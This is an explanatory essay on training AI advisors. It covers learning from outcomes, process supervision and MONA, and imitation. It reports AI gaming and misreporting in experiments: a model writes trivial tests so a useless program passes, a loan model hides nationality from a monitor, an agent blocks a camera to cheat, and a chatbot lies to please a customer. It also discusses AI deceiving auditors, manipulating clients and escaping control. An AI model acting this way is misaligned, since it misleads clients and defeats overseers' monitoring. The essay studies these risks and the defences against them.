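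Live training also works. Han and colleagues trained three small models on next-day events for eight days, with up to 500 questions a day. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved in all three, and on some days a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search. The models could look up prediction market odds, so they may partly have learned to use other people's forecasts better.

The method also helps models that start out stronger. In March 2026, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* described training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 resolved questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

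These systems show that a model can learn from real outcomes to give honest probabilities. However, nobody acted on the forecasts during training, so the models could raise their scores only by being right. If clients act on an advisor's predictions, the advisor may also be able to raise its score by making those predictions come true.

### Advice that another agent follows

More recently, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a small model to advise other AI agents in the middle of a task. They stopped an agent partway through and had the advisor write 16 different pieces of advice. The agent then continued from the same point once with each piece, and training reinforced the advice that more often led to success. The agent was not trained, and nobody judged whether the advice sounded sensible.

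On questions that require combining several facts from supplied passages, the agent's success rate rose from 22% without an advisor to 47% with the trained one. It was 23% with the same advisor before training and 29% with Kimi K3, a far larger model, as the advisor. The trained advisor also helped three agents it had never worked with, by 9 to 13 percentage points. When those agents had to search Wikipedia instead, the gains shrank to between 1 and 6 points. On an unfamiliar web-search task, one version of the advisor lowered a stronger agent's success rate from 49% to 45%.

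This is good evidence that an advisor can learn things from outcomes that a capable evaluator would not have thought to ask for. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The researchers could rerun the same client from the same moment with different advice, which gets around the dishwasher problem, and they learned within one training run whether the advice had worked.

Polezhaev and colleagues also warn that on short, easy tasks, the advisor's best strategy may be to solve the problem itself and tell the agent to copy the answer. This may be fine if the client is a machine and only the answer matters. A tutor rewarded for correct homework would have the same incentive, and its students would learn very little.

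### Luck and delay

A single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of advice. The shopkeeper could lose money after following excellent advice, or do well despite following terrible advice. Suppose one style of advice leads to success 55% of the time and another 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 1,600 shopkeepers for each style and would have to wait a year for their accounts.

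Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, directly measured how much luck in outcomes hinders learning. He trained a small model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first run scored the model against the correct answer. The second treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a random yes or no with that chance, and scored the model against the result. The third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 examples, the model was right about 75% of the time in the first run and 65% in the second, which was slightly worse than the 67.5% in the third, where the reward gave no information about the answers.

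When Levy trained models on the outcomes of forecasting questions, they came to answer 50% to every question. He had more success using current market prices as the target, and concluded that outcomes alone were too noisy at that scale.

Part of the trouble came from the training method, which in Levy's version divided each reward by the spread of rewards among the answers to the same question. Suppose that an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model drafts two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so the honest 90% forecast scores higher on average. But dividing by the spread makes those two gaps the same size, so training favors the 100% forecast, which scores higher nine times out of ten.

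Turtel and colleagues saw this in their 2025 experiments. With the rescaling, 39% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, only 8% were that extreme, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese, and the researchers had to add penalties for both. In a note from October 2026, Levy writes that he regrets not removing the rescaling and that this weakens his results on outcomes. Another developer, ivy0, reports larger gains in *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* after switching from market prices to real resolutions and improving the training environment. Enough data and careful methods therefore seem able to overcome noise, at least for questions that resolve quickly and in large numbers.

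Many decisions have few similar cases. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest training on outcomes where there are many similar cases and on market prices where there are few, as with presidential elections. But there is no market price for whether a particular shopkeeper should open a second branch. Lee and colleagues add that a forecaster can earn a high reward for an extreme guess its reasoning doesn't support, whereas a wrong method seldom produces the right answer to a mathematics problem.

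Delay is harder to fix than noise. Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of their questions because no answer was available by the following evening. The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* were for events days or weeks away. Decisions about health and careers, which made up about half of the personal guidance requests Anthropic counted, often take years to show results. An advisor that learns only from fast results will get most of its practice on questions unlike these.

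Trials of AI tutors illustrate some of the difficulties of using slower outcomes as feedback. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, in which half of the 48 mathematics classes used an AI tutor in some lessons. Test scores in those classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.027, almost no effect, to 0.488, a very large one. During the trial, Google replaced the model behind the tutor with a newer one. The result is also a single number for 113,344 messages between the tutor and its students, so it doesn't show which messages helped.

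Other trials from the same year had different results. Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, found that Khan Academy produced similarly small gains in Tennessee schools with or without an AI tutor. Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at a US university by 0.37 standard deviations. These results don't contradict one another, because the tutors, students and lessons differed. But a developer who wanted to reward good tutoring would reach different conclusions depending on which trial it consulted.

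### Whose outcome counts

Someone also has to decide which outcome to measure. In the Sierra Leone trial, students who started out stronger gained more. The benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prior skill, which implies a gain of roughly 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below average and 0.45 for one the same distance above. The tutor therefore did well if the outcome is the average score, but did harm if it is the gap between strong and weak students. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress and says that such tools should help most the students who need it most. Training a tutor on average scores would not push it toward that goal.

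Even in forecasting, where the score seems objective, someone has to choose the questions. *Curating the Future* reports that training a model directly on questions generated from daily news made it worse, but that careful selection from the same kind of material produced useful training data.

The utility measure in Liang and colleagues' experiments also involves a choice. It counts leaving the shop with nothing as neutral, which suits someone browsing for a television but not someone whose refrigerator has just broken. Profit likewise leaves out the shopkeeper's dislike of vending machines. Her own rating after a year would include it, but that rating would again rely on a human judgement that the advisor can influence, and the advisor might have had a year of conversations in which to do so.

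## The view that reasoning should be judged before results are known

If the shopkeeper rates her advisor only after a year, the advisor has a year to win her over. A panel could instead judge the reasoning behind the advice before she acts on it, and keep the score whatever the outcome. In the shop example, the panel gave the flattering yes a 3 because the sales figures didn't support it, without waiting for the second branch to fail.

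The panel's score is a kind of approval, and the most developed version of this view builds on Christiano's approval-directed agents. This version adds rules about which facts may affect a score and which past actions training may credit for that score. The rules matter because a model can learn to cheat even when someone grades every step.

### Trusting a plan before anyone has tried it

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for judging reasoning in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They observed that people often trust things they have never seen work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

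Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. That person could define the question, search for studies, discard any with unsuitable participants or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A supervisor can check each step without waiting to see whether anyone's health improves. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to break long tasks into short steps like these and train AI on human demonstrations and ratings of each step.

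Judging reasoning before results are known would help most with questions whose answers arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy over several decades. Ought worried that AI would otherwise improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations. It also expected capable systems to game any measure of results once gaming it became easier than doing the work. But it admitted that training a whole system on one measure of success can almost always produce a better score on that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones.

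A year later, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) suggested that grading steps might not reduce performance. The company trained one reward model on grades for each step of a solution and another on whether the final answer was right. A language model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on steps picked correct solutions more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. Researchers call the performance that a developer gives up for safety an alignment tax. OpenAI described the tax here as negative, since grading steps had improved performance. It did not know whether the result would hold in other fields, where a step is seldom as clearly right or wrong as in mathematics.

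The advantage of grading steps may not be fundamental. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, if the data cover the possible steps well enough, the amount of data needed to learn from final results and the amount needed to learn from step grades differ by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, so the gap can't grow exponentially as the reasoning gets longer. They also showed that a developer who can check results can calculate ideal step grades from them. A step's grade is how much it raises the expected final reward above what the model would get on average from that point.

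Grading by results is an attractive shortcut for a mathematics problem, but for an advisor it gives up most of what Ought wanted, because a recommendation would earn a high grade for leading to profits even if nobody understood how.

### Grading steps and keeping results out

People use "process feedback" to mean two different precautions. One is grading reasoning that people can read, and the other is keeping real consequences out of the training signal. A developer who grades readable steps by their results takes only the first precaution, because the consequences still affect the training signal.

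Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a version in 2022 that depends on keeping the consequences of the AI's actions out of its feedback. Steven Byrnes pieced together the details in a long exchange with him and described them in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). The AI thinks for a limited time, does one thing, and thinks again. While it thinks, it cannot contact people or use the live internet, though it may consult a stored copy of the web. It then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. For a small share of these proposals, auditors pause the system and judge how reasonable the step looks without carrying it out. Training applies that judgement only to what the AI did since its previous step.

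Process feedback in Karnofsky's sense does not require anyone to read the AI's thinking. One of Byrnes's examples qualifies even though the AI thinks for five hours before proposing an email and no human can see any of that thinking. Ought's version puts more weight on limiting how much hidden computation goes into each step.

Without the restriction on what training adjusts, the advisor would have an incentive to make the panel more lenient even if the panel graded only reasoning, because an early message could earn credit for generous grades later.

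### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues, who were at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a training method. MONA is short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds up present and future rewards, MONA replaces the future ones with someone's opinion. In situation $s_i$, it looks for the action $a$ that scores best on

$$\arg\max_{a}\left( r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)\right)$$

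Here $r^I$ is the action's immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action will help later. The evaluator can take as long as she likes to make the estimate. She can listen to the agent's explanation, consult a prediction market or commission a research project, but she can't look at what the action led to. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, as long as each step seems worthwhile to her when the agent proposes it.

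In an invented example, an advisor first proposes how to measure a shopkeeper's success, and then advises her. The panel gives 0.8 to a thorough measure that includes her working hours and 0.7 to a vague one. The advice would then score 0.6 on the thorough measure and 1.0 on the vague one. Ordinary training rewards the proposal for the sum of both scores, so it reinforces the vague measure, by 1.7 to 1.4. MONA rewards the proposal only for the panel's score, so it reinforces the thorough measure, by 0.8 to 0.7. If the panel had rated the vague measure higher, MONA would have trained the advisor to propose that one.

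Farquhar and colleagues call the kind of trick involving the vague measure multi-step reward hacking, meaning that the high reward requires at least two steps. Their main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, concerns what they call control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. When an ordinary agent acts, it has a control incentive over every situation and reward through the end of the task, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

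The proof uses a causal diagram. A later event matters to the agent only if it lies on a path from the action to a reward that counts, and under MONA no later reward counts. However, approval for the current step does count, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the evaluator about that step. The theorem also does not rule out harm by chance, because a MONA agent with no incentive to pursue a harmful plan can still carry it out if each step happens to look good.

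For a chatbot that gives one answer and receives one score, MONA is nearly the same as ordinary training, since there are no later rewards to leave out. It makes a difference for advisors that deal with the same client or panel many times, or that help decide how others will judge them.

### Three tasks with a loophole

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, each of which allowed a multi-step hack. Two of the tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Within each task, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

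In the programming task, Gemini first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of these tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. Gemini was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

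After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was cheating heavily. Given the problem of sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The tests were correct, and the program passed all of them. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary model's measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but it did worse on tests the researchers had kept back.

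The ordinary model's tests had shown a hint of trouble earlier, on a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of words. They contained only single words or nothing at all, while the MONA model also tried whole sentences and a string of spaces. MONA gave the model no reason to narrow its tests, but the reward didn't favour variety either, so the variety presumably came from habits the model already had. If an advisor started with worse habits, its panel would need to notice what was missing.

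The second task simulated a loan office. The model summarised an application and then, seeing only the summary, accepted or rejected it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitoring model penalised any reference to it in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

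The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. The ordinary model scored higher while receiving almost no penalties, because its summaries conveyed nationality indirectly, in a form that the monitor missed and the deciding step could use. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

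A mistake in one experiment suggests that the penalty was not what taught the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers got a sign wrong and rewarded references to nationality instead of penalizing them, but the model still avoided mentioning nationality openly and passed it on in disguise. They think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality. The incentive to pass it on came from the reward for the final decision.

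The third task was a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box, but the researchers wanted it to push in only one. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An agent with a one-step horizon and good approval pushed in only one. MONA could even retrain an agent that initially blocked the camera every time.

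The approval in this task came from a policy that already did the right thing, and no panel of business experts has such a policy. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent failed more often. Lengthening the horizon by a few steps could make up for the errors without causing cheating, but lengthening it further brought the cheating back. When they removed the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

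### The dispute over hindsight

Under MONA, the evaluator rates advice using foresight, before its results are known. Under RLHS, the method that Liang and colleagues used to stop a chatbot from lying about televisions, she rates it after seeing its simulated consequences. Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that foresight, with other safeguards, will be safer for future systems that are much more capable than people.

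One experiment in the loan office tested a form of hindsight. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from the summary, and the resulting reward served as the approval, replacing a model's rating of the summary. The model in training still had a horizon of one step, so it had no incentive to help its own later steps. But because its approval now depended on the frozen copy's decision, it quickly learned to write summaries that led the copy to decide by nationality, and the multi-step hack returned.

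More generally, they rank ways of producing approval by how much depends on what the agent achieves. In rough order from safest to least safe, with the main weakness of each:

| How the evaluator arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if she finished the task herself | Rules out plans that she couldn't complete |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Rules out plans whose point she can't see |
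| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee a high reward and not mention that the agent will get it by cheating |
| Finishes the task herself, usually in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Gives nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world and uses the result | Is ordinary training |

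Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and their main experiments used this kind of approval. RLHS seems closest to having the evaluator finish the task in a simulator, because a simulated client acts on the advice and then rates it.

The loan experiment shows a real risk of using hindsight, but it is a poor guide to how RLHS would do at its own task. The researchers built the loan office so that the final reward favoured discrimination, and approval that took that reward into account was bound to favour discrimination too. In the shopping experiments, the final measure was whether the customer got a television she could use, which is more or less what everyone wanted. Feedback given in hindsight reflects whatever the measure of results contains, including its faults, so an advisor trained on simulated profits would still recommend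 the vending machines.

MONA, however, would not have stopped the lie about the television. The chatbot claims that a set has 8K resolution, the customer is pleased, and the chatbot is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot prevent sycophancy, because telling someone what they want to hear takes only one step. For that they would rely on scalable oversight, meaning methods that help evaluators judge work they could not judge well alone. An assistant that had read the product listing would catch this lie for the evaluator, but it would be less help with a confident claim about next year's demand for vending machines.

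The papers tested different tasks, so neither shows which method gives better advice overall. Judging advice in hindsight seems better for products whose faults a buyer will discover at home. The case for MONA is stronger when an advisor handles a client's affairs for years and can affect the figures she uses to judge it.

The ban on seeing results is also not absolute. In the discussion of the MONA researchers' post about their method, one of them considered an agent that books restaurants by clicking on web pages. He recommended letting the evaluator see the page that appears after each click, because this would prevent silly mistakes and seemed safe. For an advisor, the equivalent would be showing the evaluator the client's reply. A panel that saw how delighted she was might well raise its score, which would restore some of the incentive to delight her.

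### Thinking that nobody sees

Byrnes was unimpressed when he first encountered process feedback. He wrote that calling it process-based was "almost a shell game". The steps an AI prints form a process that people can follow, but each step is itself the outcome of thinking they can't see. An AI might use that thinking to plan an escape and then print whatever served the plan.

After his exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes accepted a narrower claim, that Karnofsky's proposal prevents training from escalating an AI's underhand behaviour. Suppose an AI gets better results by doing something slightly underhand, such as gaining undeserved influence over the people it works with, and nobody notices. Training on results reinforces the behaviour, so the AI does more of it and becomes better at hiding it. This doesn't happen if training never rewards real-world results. One of the MONA researchers later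 confirmed, in the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post, that MONA is the same idea as Karnofsky's proposal.

Auditors can still be wrong, and training will reward an AI for exploiting their mistakes. Byrnes expects an AI's explanations of its proposals to become more elaborate over time, then subtly manipulative, and plainly false where the auditors can't check. Karnofsky answered that making a step look better than it is isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes was inclined to agree. But an advisor's steps are its advice, so its client is harmed if they look better than they are.

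A commenter raised a similar worry with Farquhar and colleagues, asking whether a computer-using agent would learn to impress its judges instead of getting anything done. The same researcher who discussed restaurant bookings thought that a fairly weak agent would be inefficient but still useful. An inattentive evaluator might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked on "Book". At the next step she would see the menu, approve going back, and be unlikely to repeat the mistake. This reply depends on being able to go back, which a shopkeeper who has signed a ten-year lease can't simply do.

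Keeping results out of training also doesn't determine what goals a model will learn. Auditors give higher scores to steps they expect to turn out well, so an AI has to predict the future to predict their scores. Byrnes thinks a capable AI would probably come to care about some of these future events, because doing so would usually help it score well during training. It might then meet a situation where pursuing them meant deceiving its auditors, and a low score could come too late to correct it. Karnofsky thought this problem noticeably less likely than problems caused by rewarding unintended results. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reason its way to an action that commits its later selves to some goal, even though their method gives it no incentive to do so.

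### What ignoring results costs

Byrnes mainly objects that an AI trained this way might not be able to do anything important. He compares it to an employee who believes, every time he writes an email, that the world will end just before he presses send and that his boss will then judge the email. Even a lazy employee in the real world cares a little about whether the recipient will reply, but this one cares only to the extent that his boss would have considered it.

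Auditing an AI's proposals is hard largely because the boss hasn't been doing the work. In one example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question may be vital or pointless, and the boss can't tell which without knowing a lot about the design so far. She has to pick out the question that moves the project forward from perhaps a million similar ones, not just confirm that it is sensible, because the AI will propose whichever question scores best. Byrnes suspects that a good enough audit would mean redoing a large part of the project.

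He expects particular trouble with gathering information. Suppose an AI working on laser sensors says it is unsure about a safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for \$225. The auditors don't know whether it is really unsure. They can reward requests that seem likely to clear up some confusion, but the AI's actual confusion may be about something else. This seems a serious problem for advisors, since asking the right questions is a large part of the job. A panel can reward an advisor for asking the shopkeeper sensible questions about her rent and sales, but it will find it harder to reward the unusual question that the advisor, having read her accounts, actually needs answered.

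MONA also misses good ideas that nobody recognises, like the chess move that Christiano's overseer mistook for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues give the real example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, and accept that MONA would be very unlikely to find it. They consider this loss acceptable when a strange plan could be either brilliant or disastrous and the evaluator can't tell which.

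They argue that a MONA agent can do more than its evaluator could do herself, since judging a plan is usually easier than thinking of one. They prove a version of this for the case where the approval for each action equals the reward that would follow if an expert took over afterward. A MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert, because in every situation it can choose the expert's action or one that leads to something better. If the approval instead assumes that a perfect agent takes over, the MONA agent's choices are perfect too. But both proofs assume that the evaluator estimates the later rewards correctly, and Byrnes's examples are about why she couldn't.

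The experiments don't settle this. True performance improved under MONA in both language-model tasks, so the method can teach a model something useful. But each task had only two steps, while an aeroplane project might have thousands. Two steps give an agent little time to learn things its evaluator doesn't know.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested imperfect approval by replacing the perfect approval in the same camera grid with a learned one. Two simple models estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the difference between them served as the approval. The table compares his best run with the results that Farquhar and colleagues released.

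| Training | Cheated | Did as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, original data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath thinks that the agent in the last row did so badly because it had not trained for long enough. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most of his settings also had only one run each. The lack of cheating is hard to interpret too, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage the harder trick with the camera. With longer training, the agent might learn either to do the task or to cheat.

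Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and MONA would usually lower measured performance. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and monitoring can't catch them all. They compared training a model against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

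In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes still rejected MONA, mainly because it would make models less capable. But he thought something like it was already limiting the harm from ordinary chatbot training, which mostly rewards single answers. He saw similar limits in training on tasks with automatic checks, such as programs that must pass tests, and thought developers might loosen them to get more capable models. A commenter replied that any training rewards actions only over a limited period, and that if this period is short, secretly gaining power won't bring reward in time, even for a system trained on results.

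That argument gets weaker as tasks get longer. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay had changed his mind about this, and now doubted that developers could split many AI tasks into pieces small enough to keep the periods short. Advice has the same difficulty. A panel can judge a television recommendation in one sitting, but helping someone through a career change may take two years of conversations, and the purpose of an early conversation may not be clear until much later.

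## The view that advisors should imitate good human advice

An advisor trained on scores can learn to fool whoever gives them, whether that is a client, a panel or an accountant adding up a year's profits. Imitation training uses no scores and corrects the model only where its advice differs from a good human advisor's, so the model isn't rewarded for pleasing a listener or changing events.

### What the training corrects

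For a client's question $x$ and an advisor's written answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of questions and answers, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives the token the advisor wrote next. The developer fixes $D$ before training starts. The formula contains none of the model's own answers, so their consequences cannot affect the loss.

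Suppose that 70% of experienced advisors would give the shopkeeper the honest warning about a second branch, 25% the flattering yes and 5% the push for vending machines. If each answer is treated as a single item, a model that gives them the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.75. A model that gave the warning a probability of 40%, the flattery 10% and the push 50% would have a loss of 1.25, however much money vending machines make. But a model that never flattered anyone would also have a higher loss than one that matched the advisors and flattered a quarter of its clients.

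### Human ends and human means

Byrnes doubts that judging an AI's steps is enough to make it safe, but he is more comfortable with imitation. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he considers a system trained almost entirely to imitate human text, with very little reinforcement learning. If this could produce AI capable of transforming society, he would mostly accept Karnofsky's argument that the AI would plan ahead only when both its aims and its methods were typical of people, which would exclude launching a coup against humanity.

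In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI must have some way of finding actions that work if it is to do something difficult. It can search for actions that bring about a future it wants. Byrnes expects this to make it ruthless by default, because the search will use any means available. Or it can predict what a skilled human would do and do that. Since most people aren't ruthless, an AI that imitates them isn't either. He thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitation.

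Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a similar case about human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would let everyone die. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, which its training discourages.

One of the six objections Cohen and Hutter answer comes from Yudkowsky. Predicting people well may require a model to choose what to think about. Some part of the model might then pursue accurate predictions as a goal, and control over the world would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation that ends when the model outputs its prediction. The simplest explanation of the part's experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it has no reason to seek influence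 outside that computation.

The argument is weaker for situations that no human has been in. For example, nobody has seen what a person would do with total power, so an advisor has no such behavior to copy. Avoiding extinction is also a low standard for an advisor, since one that imitates a dishonest salesman can meet it and still sell people the wrong television.

### Copying people's faults

Human advisors flatter and manipulate their clients too. Carroll and colleagues write that language models trained on internet text seem to pick up persuasive and manipulative behaviour. They warn that looking only at a system's objective can miss manipulation that comes from the data. A model trained by imitation is rewarded for predicting manipulative words wherever an advisor used them, even though it isn't rewarded for the effects of the manipulation.

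Imitation can also reproduce people's goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a model trained on text from many kinds of people may infer from a prompt what kind of person is speaking and write what someone with that person's goals would write. If an advisor in the training data earned commission on leases, an accurate copy would steer clients towards signing them, although nobody pays the copy a commission. Telling the model to make only true statements is not a reliable fix, because people who promise to tell the truth sometimes lie or make mistakes. Copying also spreads a fault much further, since one model can talk to millions of clients.

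A developer could copy only good advisors, but someone has to decide who they are. Keeping the conversations that clients rated highly will teach the model flattery, and keeping those that led to high profits will teach it to push for vending machines. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think that training a model on examples selected for high reward is essentially the same as training it on the reward directly. Selecting from old human advice seems somewhat safer than training on the reward directly, because it can only favour tricks that some advisor has already used. A developer loses this protection by letting the model write new advice to select from.

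### Going beyond the people copied

Byrnes mainly objects that imitation won't take AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. People left to themselves for that long invented science and industry, and he doubts that language models as they were in early 2026 could do anything similar. He argues that a system capable of this would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep based on what they achieve, and that over the centuries this selection would outweigh whatever the system had learned from imitation.

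A commenter replied that a perfect imitator would invent things as people do, so a model that fails to invent them is failing to imitate. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate "Joe today" and also Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the way Joe learns during that month. The abilities of the strongest models don't settle this disagreement, because those models also receive a good deal of reinforcement learning.

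The limit might not matter for much everyday advice. A copy of the country's best retail advisor would serve a shopkeeper well. The limit matters more for problems that no advisor has solved, where the MONA paper claims its method can go further than imitation. But imitation can also be extended.

One proposal is to copy a person who has help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes imitative amplification, a version of the method that Christiano developed for helping overseers. A person answers questions with help from a model, and a developer trains the model to imitate the answers. The person then answers harder questions with help from the improved model, and the cycle repeats. If the first model stands in for one person, and the person can ask the model three smaller questions each time, the next model stands in for four people. The one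 after that stands in for 13, and after five rounds the model stands in for 364.

With perfect copying and unlimited training, the result would be an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger wants each model to choose its answer by how closely it matches this standard, without regard to the answer's consequences. Otherwise, it might give simpler and less useful answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict. The method also depends on people being able to break hard questions into easier ones. It would fail on a problem that needs a flash of insight no group of people working this way could reproduce.

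Approval-based amplification still uses an assisted person, but that person rates the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. Hubinger thinks this might produce ideas no human would have had. However, it rewards the model for fooling the person, and the person's assistants have learned under the same incentive. If the flaws in convincing but bad ideas took a long time to appear, as they would with a second branch, the method could look better than imitation until then.

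Hubinger mentions a way to use ratings without this incentive. The evaluator works out her own answer before seeing the model's, then rates the model's answer by how close it is to hers. A panel member who had already written "don't open the branch" would have to give the flattering yes a low score. This makes the rating a form of imitation, so it also loses ideas the evaluator would not have had.

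### Predicting a better advisor

Hubinger and colleagues suggest another way for a model to do better than the people in its training data. They treat a language model as predicting what text would appear in the world, and a prompt as evidence about the text's source. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote the introduction to a report that supposedly presented one.

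A developer could use this to ask for the letter an outstanding retail consultant would write after a week with the shopkeeper's accounts, even if no such letter exists. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect plain imitation to outperform the people it copies, whereas a predictor might describe the work of people more able than any in its training data. Even a predictor could not safely go beyond what some conceivable group of humans could do. The ARC example also shows a weakness, since a report may claim to solve a problem without solving it.

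Asking for better work can also change whose work the model predicts. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. As AI systems improve, a request for outstanding advice may lead a model to predict the advice of another AI, which could have harmful aims. GPT-3.5 once generated an article about the future of AI that ended with a statement that an AI had written it. Hubinger and colleagues recommend making requests gradually more ambitious and stopping when the answers stop improving, because asking for more than the model can do adds risk without benefit.

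Predictions can also influence events. If a model predicts that a share price will fall and people sell in response, the prediction may come true. Training on old text neither rewards nor discourages taking this effect into account, because the model's own predictions never affected anything in the data. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might therefore end up choosing predictions that make themselves true.

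### Explaining what people say

Bengio and colleagues want to replace imitation with a system they call Scientist AI, which does not pursue goals or try to please anyone. One part proposes theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

A Scientist AI differs from an imitator in how it treats what people write. If the training data contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", an imitator learns to produce that sentence in similar contexts. A Scientist AI would try to explain why someone wrote it. The sentence may be true, or the writer may have been mistaken or had another reason to say it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a sports pundit who makes cautious predictions to protect his reputation. An imitator would copy his caution, while a Scientist AI should be able to separate his motives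 from the team's chances.

The shopkeeper would get an estimate of the probability that a second branch would cover its rent, and would then decide for herself. The system would learn from a fixed set of data, without feedback from the world, and training would change only its parameters. It would not remember earlier questions. Each question would have one correct probability given the data, so the system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. Contradictory questions are an exception because any probability can be valid for them, and the designers therefore want to detect and reject them.

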